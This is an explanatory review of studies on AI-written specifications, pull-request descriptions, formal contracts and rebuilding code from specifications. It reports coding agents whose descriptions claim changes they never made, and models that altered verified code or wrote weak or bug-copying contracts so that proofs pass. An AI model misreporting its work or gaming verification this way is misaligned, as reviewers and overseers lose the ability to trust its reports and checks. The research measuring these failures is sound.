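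The models wrote the requirements from the dependency graph and project files, and the judge checked them against the same material. Neither had the full source code, so the judge could mark down a correct guess or accept a false claim. Requirements about qualities such as security and speed scored worse than those about what the program does, unsurprisingly, since a dependency graph reveals little about security or speed. Nobody calibrated the scores against human ratings. The judge gave similar scores on three runs, but it could have made the same mistakes each time. Sas and colleagues therefore use the scores for comparison and don't treat them as measurements of truth.

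Ghrab and colleagues found a similar gap on a much smaller scale. Four AI judges rated documentation that eight models had written for PyMedPhys, a medical physics library. Seven of the eight models scored higher for clarity than for faithfulness to the code. GPT-5 nano, for example, received 4.5 for clarity and 3.2 for faithfulness.

AI judges can give top marks to a polished document that lacks the facts a reader needs. Wang and colleagues describe an AI judge that gave full marks for completeness and usefulness to two documents about the same feature of Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. When another model tried to fill in four missing details about the feature, it got all four right with one document and none with the other. Wang and colleagues picked this case to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often judges fail this way.

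### Descriptions of changes

Reviewers often read AI-written descriptions of code changes in pull requests. Some agents assemble these descriptions from commit messages, the short notes saved with each step of the work. If an agent adds a feature in one step and removes it in a later one, the description may still include the feature. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) recommends that developers have agents reason over the whole change instead of combining commit messages.

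*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents. A simple formula scored each pull request on whether the length of the description suited the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its language matched the type of task. The formula flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%, as seriously mismatched.

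That figure is not the rate of false descriptions. Two of the researchers checked the formula by labelling 600 pull requests by hand. About a quarter of the pull requests it flagged were not clear mismatches, and it missed 45% of the clear mismatches. The formula also doesn't test whether a particular statement is true. If an agent wrote that it had raised the free-shipping threshold to 150 when its code set it to 200, the length, file types and task would all still match.

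The hand-labelled cases show more about the kinds of error. Gong and colleagues read 974 pull requests, many of them chosen because the formula had flagged them, and found 432 with a partial or complete mismatch between the description and the code change. In 45.4% of these, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made. Another 22.0% understated the change, and 18.8% contained placeholder or generic text. Some of the claimed changes may have been plans that the agent never carried out, since the researchers advise reviewers to check for an empty change and for phrases announcing that work is about to start.

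Developers accepted 28% of the flagged pull requests and 80% of the rest. Much of this gap comes from GitHub Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests and had only 3% of them accepted. Without Copilot, the rates are about 62% for flagged pull requests and 82% for the rest. Developers may have rejected some of the flagged pull requests because the work was unfinished, regardless of the description.

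*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports a more reassuring result, that agents' descriptions matched their code changes about as closely as people's did. On one measure, which converts text and code into lists of numbers and compares them, the average similarity was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people. Such a measure is better at detecting that a description and a code change concern the same subject than at detecting a false claim. When Gong and colleagues used a similar method to look for mismatches, it flagged 60% of all pull requests, and only 8% of its flags in the hand-labelled sample were correct.

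## Do formal specifications written by AI from code expose its bugs?

Someone has to check a sentence like "orders above 100 ship free" against the code. If a model writes the same rule in a formal language, a verifier can do this for every permitted input. But the verifier doesn't check whether the rule matches what the shop wants, so a rule that copies a bug from the code will pass.

Formal descriptions of a function usually take the form of a contract, which combines its preconditions and postconditions. To get one, researchers give a model the source code, a few examples of the specification language, and an instruction to add annotations without editing the code. Most of the studies below use JML, a language for Java, or ACSL, a similar one for C. In both, the annotations sit in comments that the compiler ignores. A model might write this JML contract for a Java version of the shop's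 function:

```java
//@ requires total >= 0;
//@ ensures total > 100 ==> \result == 0;
//@ ensures total <= 100 ==> \result == 8;
int shippingFee(int total) {
    if (total > 100) return 0;
    return 8;
}
```

Here `requires` introduces a precondition, `ensures` introduces a postcondition, `==>` means "implies", and `\result` is the value the function returns. The verifier turns the code and contract into logical statements about each path through the function and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a statement false. One path returns 8 when the total is at most 100, so the solver looks for a total in that range for which the contract requires a different fee. It finds none, and it finds no counterexample on the other path either, so the proof succeeds.

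If the contract used `total >= 100` and `total < 100` instead, the proof would fail at an order of exactly 100 and expose the bug. But proofs also fail for reasons unrelated to bugs. The solver may run out of time, or the model may have left out a loop invariant that the verifier needs.

### What a successful proof can hide

In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) collected contracts for 782 short Java methods and examined the ones a verifier accepted. The contracts came from six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from the older tools Houdini and Daikon. Of the 14,936 accepted contracts, 22.7% had no postcondition. More than half of those had no annotations at all, so the verifier had nothing to refute. In another 5.6%, the model had changed the code, usually the body of the method, so the proof was about a different program.

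*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) also found that models changed the code. VeriFast is a verifier that specialises in how programs use memory. The researchers gave three models 303 C functions with a description of the intended behaviour, in English or in formulas, and asked for everything else a proof would need. VeriFast accepted 31.4% of the 2,727 results. In 9% of the results, the models had changed the code's behaviour. More than half of these changes stopped the program from compiling, which is easy to notice. Some of the others added or deleted an `if` statement, which is harder to spot.

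The contracts kept or strengthened the intended behaviour in 92% of the results. The share was 83% when the models received the intent in English and 97% when they received it as formulas. Fan and colleagues also repaired a sample of failed proofs by hand. They traced 94% of the errors to the models' poor knowledge of VeriFast, such as its syntax or the hints it needs about memory, so a failed proof was weak evidence of a fault in the program.

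A precondition can also make a proof meaningless. For example, any program satisfies the contract "if the total is both negative and above 0, the fee is 500", because no total is both. On the smaller of the two benchmarks that Misu and colleagues used, the verifier accepted Houdini's contracts for 94% of the methods, compared with 68% for the best combination of model and prompt. Houdini deletes the guesses that a checker refutes, but nothing refuted its guesses about preconditions in this experiment, so contradictory ones remained. In 90.7% of its accepted contracts that had a postcondition, the precondition ruled out every valid input.

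Comparing tools by their proof rates favours those that produce the weakest specifications. *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2026) compared three models with two rule-based tools on 355 C programs. The rule-based tools had higher average proof rates, but they only add standard safety conditions, such as that a program never divides by zero. The models also produced annotations meant to describe what the programs were for, although some of their annotations were trivially true.

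### Measuring whether a contract says enough

One way to measure a contract's strength is to test it on mutants, which are copies of the program that each contain one small deliberate fault. A strong contract should cause the verifier to reject them. Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025) used this method in *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* for FormalBench, a set of 700 Java programs that they had checked by hand. They define a contract's completeness rate as the share of mutants that fail verification against it.

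With a simple prompt, the better models produced contracts that the verifier accepted for only about 10% of the programs. DeepSeek-V3 had the best result, 16.6%, with a prompt that broke the task into steps. For programs with loops, the rate was below 10%. Among the accepted contracts, those from the better models typically caught 80% to 90% of the mutants. Models have improved a great deal since, but the method is still in use, and Misu and colleagues found problems with it.

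Their example is a method that switches a letter between upper and lower case and leaves other characters alone. A model wrote a contract that required only that a lowercase letter become some uppercase letter, so it would allow "a" to become "Q". It also excluded valid inputs such as "+". The contract caught 36% of 33 mutants, while an exact one caught 94% and an empty one 9%. These scores rank the contracts correctly, but the empty one should have scored zero. It got credit because the verifier failed to complete some proofs about the mutated code, regardless of the contract. The exact contract could not reach 100% because two mutants behaved exactly like the original. The 36% score also doesn't show whether to fix the precondition or the postcondition.

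Spec-Harness changes the outputs instead of the code. Like Lahiri's measures, it tests whether a contract allows correct outputs, such as "A" for the input "a", and rules out wrong ones. It also separately checks whether the precondition allows inputs that work and excludes inputs that make the method fail. Each result counts only if the verifier can prove it.

Of the contracts the verifier accepted, 65.2% passed at least three-quarters of the checks on correct outputs. Only 40.1% ruled out at least three-quarters of the wrong outputs, and 35.6% did both. These figures are approximate. Two experienced Java programmers judged 100 of the contracts and agreed with the automatic verdict on 67. Most of the disagreements involved preconditions that were too strict.

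Newer models that can run the verifier and revise their work get far more contracts accepted. On a sample of 120 FormalBench methods, the verifier accepted 87% of the contracts from an agent that Misu and colleagues built on GPT-6.1 Sol, but only 25% of the methods received a contract that met both three-quarters thresholds. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also reached 25% with the same model. When the researchers let Codex see Spec-Harness scores as it worked, the share meeting both thresholds rose to 41% on examples it had not seen, while the share the verifier accepted fell from 74% to 69%. Stronger contracts are harder to prove, so an agent that aims only for a successful proof is more likely to succeed if it writes weak ones.

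*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test. Its method, Coins, uses 164 short programming problems and Rocq, a system in which a person or model writes a proof and the computer checks each step. The models saw a description of each problem and a correct program. A specification passed if a model could prove that it accepted all of the problem's test cases (about 756 on average) and could not prove that it accepted any of ten wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 28% of its specifications passing, compared with 15% for GPT-5 and 1% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

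These scores depend as much on the difficulty of proof as on the quality of the specifications. The strongest prover, also Gemini, could complete the proofs on the correct test cases for only 30% of the specifications that experts had written for the same problems. Every model-written specification that passed the correct cases also passed the check on wrong ones, which suggests that few of them were too weak. But that check was lenient, because Gemini attempted a proof only when it had first judged that the specification accepted a wrong case.

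FormalBench, Spec-Harness and Coins all start from a program known to be correct. Someone overseeing existing software has only the code being checked, and treating that code as correct can raise a contract's score for copying a bug. For example, if the shop made mutants of its own function, one of them might replace `>` with `>=`, which would fix the bug. The contract that copies the bug would reject this mutant and score higher for it.

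### How models compare with Daikon

Models can write about anything the code mentions, whereas Daikon can only fill in its templates. In *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (2026), Arvan, Ernst (one of Daikon's creators) and Kellogg tested how much this matters. Their tool, Oca, has GPT-4.1 mini read a Java method and an outline of its class, then propose up to five properties at each entry and exit. Oca inserts these into the program, runs the project's tests, and drops any that turn out false.

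The researchers checked a sample of each tool's output by hand and found that 18% of Oca's properties were not true in general, compared with 76% of Daikon's. Oca's properties were also more informative. For example, one method in Spring, a widely used Java framework, converts a collection into another type of object. Oca reported that the method returns the collection unchanged if it already has a suitable type. Daikon reported only that the method doesn't alter one of its internal fields.

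Arvan and colleagues then used the properties in automated tests on programs with known bugs. Oca's properties exposed 9 of 25 bugs and Daikon's exposed 4. The comparison covers only five projects, mainly because Daikon's recording step took more than 72 hours on ten others.

Models also did better than Daikon at finding the line responsible for a bug. In *SemLoc* (2026), the faulty line ranked first in 32.2% of programs with constraints written by models, and in 3.8% with Daikon's properties. Daikon supplied 78 properties per program, while the models supplied only 3.4 constraints. Adding Daikon's properties to the models' constraints made the results worse, because many of the extra properties failed at places unrelated to the fault.

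Finding a bug that nobody has noticed is harder, because the program may pass all its existing tests. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, recreated this situation by running Daikon on code with 101 real bugs, using only tests that passed despite the bugs. Daikon produced postconditions for the faulty method in 78 cases, but these rarely distinguished the buggy code from the corrected version. According to Lahiri, postconditions written by a model caught one in eight of the real bugs in the same collection, including some that Daikon missed.

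The models in that experiment could use written descriptions of what each method should do, which Daikon cannot. Their advantage may therefore come as much from these descriptions as from a better reading of the code. A tool that filters a model's proposals by running the program, as Oca does, can lose this advantage. If a test included an order of exactly 100, Oca would drop the shop's real rule, as Daikon does.

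### What happens when the program is wrong

Most of these studies used programs that were correct or that the researchers treated as correct. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deliberately included incorrect ones. The study used 1,403 C programs, averaging 33 lines each, that people had written to solve 500 programming contest problems. 500 of the programs were correct, and 903 gave wrong answers to some of the contest's tests. Each problem's written description served as the requirement.

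GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the contracts in ACSL, and the researchers used a set of tools called Frama-C to try to prove that the programs satisfied them. To keep the answers concise, the researchers turned off the models' reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering, so the results don't show what these models can do with reasoning on.

For the correct programs, each model wrote contracts from three different sets of information.

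| What the model received | Contracts proved, out of 1,500 |
|---|---|
| Code only | 341 (22.7%) |
| Requirement and code | 277 (18.5%) |
| Requirement and the function's inputs and output type | 139 (9.3%) |

One problem shows how adding the requirement could lower the success rate. The task is to count the cells in a diamond that grows in steps, each adding all the neighbouring cells. The program uses the formula 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it copied the formula into the contract, and the proof was immediate. When it was also given the requirement, it defined the diamond step by step, as the problem does, and the verifier could not prove that this definition always gives the same number as the formula.

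The second contract is more informative because it links the program to the problem. The first would have passed even with a wrong formula, as long as the contract contained the same mistake. So a higher proof rate for contracts written from code alone doesn't show that they are better for finding bugs.

For the wrong programs, each model received the requirement and the code, but no warning that the code had a bug. A contract that matched the requirement should make the proof fail. Wang and colleagues sorted the results as follows.

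| Result for 903 wrong programs | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not valid ACSL | 413 | 176 | 390 |
| Proof failed, contract matched the requirement | 222 | 235 | 219 |
| Proof failed, contract did not match | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Proof failed, could not be classified | 82 | 303 | 116 |
| Proof passed, contract misled | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Proof passed, contract weak | 35 | 6 | 33 |

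Only about a quarter of the wrong programs received a contract that was valid and matched the requirement. GPT-5.5 wrote far more valid ACSL than the other two models, but its share of matching contracts was only slightly higher (26.0%, compared with 24.6% and 24.3%).

With both the requirement and the code provided, 185 of 2,709 attempts (7%) on programs that gave wrong answers produced a passing proof, as did 277 of 1,500 attempts (18%) on correct programs. Wrong programs therefore accounted for 40% of the passing proofs in this benchmark. That share would be lower in software where most functions are correct, since nearly two-thirds of the programs here were wrong. A missing proof was weak evidence of a bug, because 82% of attempts on correct programs also failed to produce one, compared with 93% on wrong programs.

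To classify the contracts, Wang and colleagues turned each one into runtime checks and ran them on up to 40 of the contest's tests. If the proof had failed, they counted the contract as matching the requirement when it rejected more than 40% of the runs that gave a wrong answer, and otherwise as not matching. If the proof had passed, they called the contract weak when it accepted at least 60% of the wrong answers and rejected no more than 10% of the right ones, and otherwise misled.

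By this count, 111 of the 185 contracts that passed were misled and 74 were weak. But the published rule for separating the two is doubtful. It would call a contract that copies a bug exactly weak, because such a contract accepts all the program's wrong answers and rejects none of its right ones. Better evidence comes from people who examined 150 contracts, 50 from each model, and labelled 48 misled and 27 weak. Their labels agreed only moderately with those of the automatic method (a kappa of 0.51 to 0.57, depending on the model).

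Misled contracts may also be more common than the table shows. About two-thirds of those in the table came from programs without loops, which made up only a fifth of the wrong programs. Proofs about loops usually fail, so a contract that copies a bug in a loop is likely to be counted among those that failed and did not match.

GPT-5.5's true success rate may be higher than 26%, because the run-time checks could not classify 303 of its contracts. GPT-5.5 often defined extra functions and logical rules that the checks could not handle. If all 303 contracts matched the requirement, the rate would be 60%. That is very unlikely, but the people who checked 50 of GPT-5.5's contracts found 15 that matched, where the automatic method found 7.

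Wang and colleagues also tried to improve the contracts with a method called RULER. A model first works out the preconditions and postconditions from the requirement alone, before using the code. It then writes the contract and revises it up to three times in response to the verifier's messages. Another prompt has a model decide when to stop, and it may stop even after a failed proof if the contract already seems to match the requirement.

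Separating the two steps made little difference without the revisions. With the revisions, the share of correct programs proved rose from 18.5% to 24.3%, and the share of wrong programs with a matching contract rose from 25.0% to 29.5%. GPT-5.5's contracts for wrong programs were best after the first revision and then got worse. When the verifier reports that the contract and code disagree, a model can remove the disagreement by changing a correct contract to fit the bug.

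The models were better at finding mismatches when they didn't have to write a formal contract. In HoarePrompt, an existing method, a model describes in plain language what is true at each step of a program, then judges whether the program meets its requirement. When Wang and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.5 on 557 of the programs, it accepted 87.5% of the correct programs and 6.4% of the wrong ones. On the full benchmark, GPT-5.5's contracts led to proofs for 25.2% of the correct programs and 3.7% of the wrong ones. The formal method accepted fewer wrong programs but failed to confirm most of the correct ones.

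### Asking for intent or implementation

*Seeking Specifications* (Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson, 2025), from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, studied DeepSeek-R1, a model whose reasoning is visible. The researchers gave it 50 C programs, including textbook exercises, well-known algorithms and functions of one or two lines. They also made versions with a subtle bug, with placeholder function names, and with both changes. The model wrote three ACSL contracts for each version without being told what the program was for. The researchers then read its reasoning to see whether it had recognised the program's purpose and found the bug.

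DeepSeek-R1 identified the code's purpose in all but 3 of nearly 600 attempts. Its reasoning mentioned the planted bug in 110 of 150 attempts when the original names were present, and removing the names made little difference. It found the bug in 28 of 30 attempts on the shortest functions but in only 9 of 30 on the well-known algorithms. One of these algorithms, Kahan summation, reduces rounding errors when a program adds many numbers. The model recognised it at once, then spent most of its reasoning on what could go in a contract for it.

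A model could find a bug and still write a contract that did not expose it. One program is meant to check whether a word reads the same backwards, but it starts one place too far to the right, so it compares the first letter with the invisible marker that ends the text. DeepSeek-R1 identified this bug in its reasoning, then decided that it had to annotate the code "as is" and wrote a contract for the faulty behaviour. Granberry and colleagues found a similar decision in every reasoning trace they examined. A person who received only the contract would not learn about the bug.

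The researchers then changed the prompt, telling the model that the code might contain bugs and that the contract should describe the intended behaviour. For the same program, the model wrote that the comparison should start at the last letter and produced a contract for a correct check. Granberry and colleagues report that the new prompt generally brought contracts closer to the intended behaviour, but they don't give a success rate. They had also asked the model to leave out loop invariants, so the study doesn't show how many of these contracts a verifier could have used to expose bugs.

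Other information in the prompt can make a model more likely to write a contract that faulty code satisfies. When the researchers added warnings from a tool that looks for possible crashes, DeepSeek-R1 wrote more preconditions. If a function crashes on an empty list, for example, a precondition that the list must not be empty lets the proof succeed and makes the caller responsible for avoiding the crash. As with the brake pedal described earlier, the crash is a bug only if the function was meant to accept empty lists.

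Asking a model to specify what code is meant to do works best when the intent is common knowledge. Any programmer knows what a palindrome check should do, and a model's training data includes many examples. For the two shops that run identical code under different policies, the model could only guess. If it guessed "100 or more", the proof would fail for both shops, exposing a real bug at the first and raising a false alarm at the second.

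## Can software be rebuilt from an AI-written specification alone?

A verifier can prove that every statement in a specification is true of the code, but it can't find behaviour that the specification leaves out. The round trip, in which a builder recreates the program from its specification alone, can reveal those omissions. If the specification of the shop's function omits the fee of 8, the builder has to guess it, and a test on an order of 20 will probably fail.

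### From clean rooms to language models

Engineers rebuilt software from specifications alone long before AI, for legal reasons. In 1982 Compaq wanted to sell a portable computer that ran every program written for the IBM PC. It could buy most of the same parts, but IBM held the copyright on the BIOS, the built-in software that starts the machine. In Internet History Podcast's *An Interview With Compaq Co-Founder and CEO Rod Canion*, Canion recalls the lawyers' warning that anyone who had even glanced at IBM's code could taint the project. Compaq therefore had one programmer read the code and write a specification of what it did. A second programmer, who had never seen the code, wrote a new BIOS from that specification.

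History of Information's *Phoenix Technologies Produces the First Commercially Available IBM PC Compatible ROM Bios* recounts that Phoenix used the same "clean room" method for a BIOS that it licensed to other manufacturers. A clean room shows that the builder did not copy the original, but not that the new program behaves like it. Compaq judged that by running existing IBM PC software on its machine. Canion says that competitors stopped short of full compatibility, perhaps because it was hard and took a long time.

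The clean-room method depends on the builder not knowing the original code, which is difficult to guarantee with AI. *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* (Willison, 2026) describes a rewrite of chardet, a Python library that detects how a text file encodes its characters. Its maintainer, Dan Blanchard, started from an empty folder and told Claude not to base anything on code under the old licence. A plagiarism detector found at most 1.29% similarity between the new version and the previous one. But Blanchard had worked on the old code for more than a decade, Claude consulted one of its files during the work, and Claude's training data very likely included the library. Blanchard acknowledged that the project lacked the traditional separation between those who know the original code and those who write the new version.

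Developers sometimes call a rebuild "clean-room" even when outsiders can't check the process. *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026) discusses seven open-source counterparts to Adobe's creative programs, which a developer reportedly made with Claude Opus 5.5. The project calls them clean-room reimplementations, but it is unclear how much of the code Claude wrote. If a model has already learned about the original program, it may be able to rebuild it with little help from the specification.

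### Measuring what a description adds

In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024) used the round trip to test language models. They gave a model a short piece of code from a larger file and asked for a description of at most 128 characters. They then replaced the code with a comment containing the description and had the same model write the missing code. An attempt counted as correct if it passed all the project's tests. For each piece of code, the model wrote three descriptions and one new version from each, and the score was the share of correct attempts.

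In one example, the code keeps a count of recently seen items and updates it when a list of recent items is full. The model's first description omitted the condition that the list must be full, and the code rebuilt from it failed. The second description included that condition, and the rebuilt code worked. The third was wrong, so the score was one in three.

Sometimes the surrounding file makes the missing code obvious. To measure this, the researchers also had the model fill the gap with only "TODO: Implement." as guidance. The forward lift is the model's score with its own descriptions minus its score with this placeholder. On a set of short Python problems, DeepSeekCoder 33B succeeded 40.2% of the time with its descriptions and about 10% without them, a lift of 30.4 points. PaLM 2-S had the smallest lift. It scored 8.3% with descriptions and slightly more without, so its few successes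 are no evidence that its descriptions were useful.

The method was meant to compare models, so a low score doesn't show whether the model described the code badly or rebuilt it badly. A model could also get a high score by copying the code into the description, and Allamanis and colleagues warn that training a model to maximise the score could lead it to do this. Later work uses the same method to judge the description itself. *SONAR* (2026), for example, scores a code summary partly by the code that a model regenerates from it.

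For whole programs, the usual measure is fidelity, the share of the tests passed by the original code that the rebuilt code also passes. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reading Code to Reading Spec*, write it as

fidelity = |Pass(*C*) ∩ Pass(*Ĉ*)| / |Pass(*C*)|

where *C* is the original program, *Ĉ* is the rebuilt one, and Pass gives the set of tests that a program passes. The formula ignores tests that the original fails, because real projects often contain known bugs and unreliable tests, and a rebuild shouldn't have to fix them.

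Suppose the shop has five tests, for orders of 20, 99, 100, 150 and 250. The tests require a shipping fee of 8 on the first two orders and free shipping on the rest. The original function charges 8 on an order of 100, so it passes four of the five. Three builders each receive a different specification.

| Specification given to the builder | Rebuilt code passes | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| "Free above 100, otherwise 8" | 20, 99, 150, 250 | 4/4 = 100% |
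| "Free at 100 or more, otherwise 8" | 20, 99, 100, 150, 250 | 4/4 = 100% |
| "Large orders ship free, otherwise 8" (builder guesses 200 or more) | 20, 99, 250 | 3/4 = 75% |

The first two specifications differ on an order of 100 but have the same fidelity, because the formula leaves out the only test that distinguishes them. The vague specification loses a quarter of its score because the builder guessed wrong. If the builder had guessed 100, perhaps because many shops use that threshold, the same specification would have scored 100%.

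Fidelity also depends on how much the tests check. Allamanis and colleagues sampled pieces of code from open-source projects, choosing only those that the projects' tests ran. They could still delete about 40% of these pieces without changing any test result, so they excluded them from the study. A specification could omit everything the excluded pieces do without losing fidelity.

### PROOF and the effect of repairs

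Zhang and colleagues tested a system called PROOF on three well-known Python projects. Flask is a framework for building websites, Seaborn draws statistical charts, and Pytest runs tests. Flask is the smallest, with 9,502 lines of code and 491 tests, and Pytest is the largest, with 37,770 lines and 4,224 tests.

PROOF works through a codebase one function at a time. For each function, a model (here Claude 5 Sonnet) fills in a form with six fields: the function's purpose, its inputs and outputs, technical properties such as whether it has side effects, the other functions it calls, the data it reads or changes, and the errors it raises or handles. The model also breaks the function's logic into ordered steps. An ordinary program then links the forms by following the calls listed in them, so the model doesn't have to infer the overall structure.

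Claude rebuilt each project from these linked forms without seeing the source. The researchers ran the original tests and used the failures to guide two rounds of repairs. They compared PROOF with three other ways of describing a codebase. RepoAgent, one of the documentation tools discussed earlier, writes free text about each function, while RPG-Encoder produces a graph with brief descriptions of each part's purpose. Grynets, Piznak and colleagues (2026) describe the third, a method from the software company EPAM, in *Specification-Based Code—Text—Code Reengineering for LLM-Mediated Software Evolution*. They argue that an ordinary summary can miss details needed to regenerate code, and that a specification for this purpose should record conditions, side effects and dependencies.

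| Tests passed, first attempt → after two repair rounds | Flask | Seaborn | Pytest |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROOF | 84.9% → 100% | 83.5% → 100% | 0% → 96.8% |
| RPG-Encoder | 57.8% → 99.2% | 3.5% → 38.9% | 0.4% → 90.5% |
| EPAM | 31.8% → 98.6% | 0% → 59.6% | 0% → 8.1% |
| RepoAgent | 4.3% → 94.6% | 30.0% → 51.3% | 0.1% → 89.8% |

The first attempts are better evidence of what the original specifications contained, because the builder had not yet received any test results. PROOF has a large lead at that stage on Flask and Seaborn. Its 100% after repairs is weaker evidence, because the same tests were used to guide the repairs and calculate the final score. Zhang and colleagues say they kept the test suite isolated from the model, but a failure report can still reveal facts that the specification omitted. If a rebuilt `shipping_fee` returns 8 for an order of 150 and the report gives 0 as the expected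 answer, that shows the builder that the free-shipping threshold is no higher than 150.

Code written from RepoAgent's free-text description of Flask passed 4.3% of the tests at first and 94.6% after two rounds of repairs. Judged by the final scores alone, the description would seem nearly as good as PROOF's. Repairs didn't make up for every poor description, though, as the Seaborn results show.

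PROOF revises the specification as well as the code during repairs, so its final specification may include behaviour learned from the failed tests. This may improve the specification, but it is no longer derived from the code alone. A stricter check would have a new builder rebuild the software from the revised specification, with no further repairs, and then run tests that were not used in the revision.

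For tightly connected software, however, the first attempt's test score can be misleadingly low. PROOF's first version of Pytest passed no tests, and one round of repairs brought it to 91.2%. Zhang and colleagues explain that a few errors in how the parts fit together can make almost every test fail, even if most of the functions are right. The initial 0% therefore understates how much of Pytest the specification described, and the later scores may overstate it.

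Claude may also have relied on memory, since all three projects are public and widely used and it had probably seen their code in training. Zhang and colleagues don't report a rebuild without a specification, the control that Allamanis and colleagues used to measure lift. PROOF's first version of Pytest passed none of the tests, but its structure was 96% similar to the original's, according to a plagiarism detector. Either a detailed step-by-step specification or memory could produce such a close match. But memory doesn't easily explain why PROOF did better than the other methods, since their descriptions went to a builder with the same training.

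PROOF's scores depend on the model too. On the first attempt at Seaborn, the rebuilt code passed 83.5% of tests with Claude 5 Sonnet, 72.1% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 55.7% with GPT-5.5 at its medium setting. Each model both wrote the specification and rebuilt the code, so a lower score could reflect weakness at either task.

### Rebuilding libraries from design documents

The rebuilding experiment by Sas and colleagues used tests that the builder never received. It covered 29 small Python libraries from the existing Commit0 benchmark. For each library, models had written the same three kinds of document that the AI judge rated, again without the full source.

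A coding agent based on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next then built each library from scratch. In one condition it received the statement of purpose, and in the other it also received the requirements and architecture. In both conditions, the agent could run 30% of the library's tests as it worked. The other 70% were held out for grading.

The agent also received an interface contract, a list of the modules (files of code), classes and functions that the tests import. Without the right names, the tests could not have run. But the contract contained part of the design, naming between 7% and 100% of a library's modules, with a median of 67%.

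| Average result | Purpose only | With requirements and architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests passed | 33.7% | 35.8% |
| Match with the original's modules, from 0 to 1 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

The gain of 2.1 percentage points in held-out tests was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 1.6-point loss to a 5.8-point gain. Results for individual libraries ranged from a loss of 21.9 points to a gain of 24.3. The improvement in structure was clearer. The match score is an F1 score, which combines the share of the agent's modules that were also in the original with the share of the original's modules that the agent created. It excludes modules named in the contract, so it covers only the 24 libraries that had other modules.

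The source material may explain this pattern. A dependency graph shows which parts a program has and how they connect, but little about what each part does in a particular case. The documents could therefore lead the agent to create a separate module for shipping fees, for example, without specifying that the fee on a small order is 8. The visible tests might already contain that fact, leaving the documents little to add.

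A stronger agent with more time might have made better use of the documents. This agent could take at most 1,000 steps, and 69% of runs used them all. It also passed only about half of the tests it could see, so many of its failures can't have come from missing information about the expected answers.

*Large-scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives* (2026) provides further evidence that models struggle to build large systems. It tested 13 models on building software projects from scratch. Their average score fell from 0.39 out of 1 for the smallest projects, which averaged 6 modules, to 0.04 for the largest, which averaged 119. A failed rebuild of a large system is therefore weak evidence against its specification.

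The agent may have remembered some of the libraries, which would raise its scores in both conditions. Sas and colleagues compared the two conditions library by library, so memory should have little effect on the difference between them, though it could still raise the pass rates. They also checked that the agent had no access to a copy of the original library. *RepoZero* (2026), a benchmark in which agents reproduce software from descriptions of its functions and four example tests, likewise prohibits agents from handing the work to existing code, since they could otherwise pass the tests by calling the original program.

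### Rebuilding one file at a time

*Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (Arman and Molybog, 2026) tested a smaller task, replacing a single file while keeping the rest of the project. It used 11 files from SymPy, a Python library for algebra and other symbolic mathematics. Gemini 3.5 Flash described each file without seeing its tests, then rebuilt it from the description. When writing the new version, it also had the surrounding folder structure and a list of the names the file had to provide, but it saw no tests and made no repairs.

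Mean fidelity over three runs per file was 0.32. One file passed every test in all three runs, and four never passed any. Some descriptions left out an import, the exact text of an error message, or a rule, such as one against changing an object after it is created. Most of the complete failures happened because the new file had a syntax error or could not be imported, so no test could run. As with Pytest, a score of 0 doesn't mean the description contained nothing useful.

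Files with longer descriptions relative to their code tended to be rebuilt with higher fidelity. Arman and Molybog measured both lengths in tokens and found a correlation of 0.88 between the description-to-code ratio and fidelity. The file that passed every test had 48 lines of code and a description 57% longer than the code. The longest file had 2,470 lines, a description about a fifth as long as the code, and a fidelity of 0.

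File size may explain part of this relationship, since long files tended to get relatively short descriptions and are also harder to rebuild. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because file length correlates less strongly with fidelity, at about −0.54 in the published figures. But 11 files from one library, two of which are versions of the same file, are too few to separate the two effects with confidence.

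The researchers then had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, improve the instructions for writing descriptions. It repeatedly revised the instructions based on the fidelity and length of the descriptions they produced. Each set of instructions was scored on fidelity, minus 0.1 for every 300 words of average length, which discouraged padding. Fidelity reached 1.0 on three training files. On two other files, it rose from 0.5 to 1.0, and the descriptions were shorter than before. This result is encouraging, but the test was very small.

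A larger test used all 11 SymPy files. The agent received a report of a real bug and had to write a complete, corrected version of the file without seeing the old one.

| What the agent received | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|
| Bug report only | 0.08 |
| Bug report and original-style description | 0.21 |
| Bug report and improved description | 0.71 |

The first row helps check whether the agent was rebuilding the files from memory. SymPy is public, and the agent may have seen these files in training, but it could rarely write a working version from the bug report alone. Memory may still have filled gaps in the descriptions. Arman and Molybog found no verbatim copying in their rebuilding experiment, and they chose files from a benchmark that AI companies try to keep out of training data, but they acknowledge that neither rules out memory. The improved descriptions also failed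 on some files, and the agent passed only 9% of the tests for the 2,470-line file.

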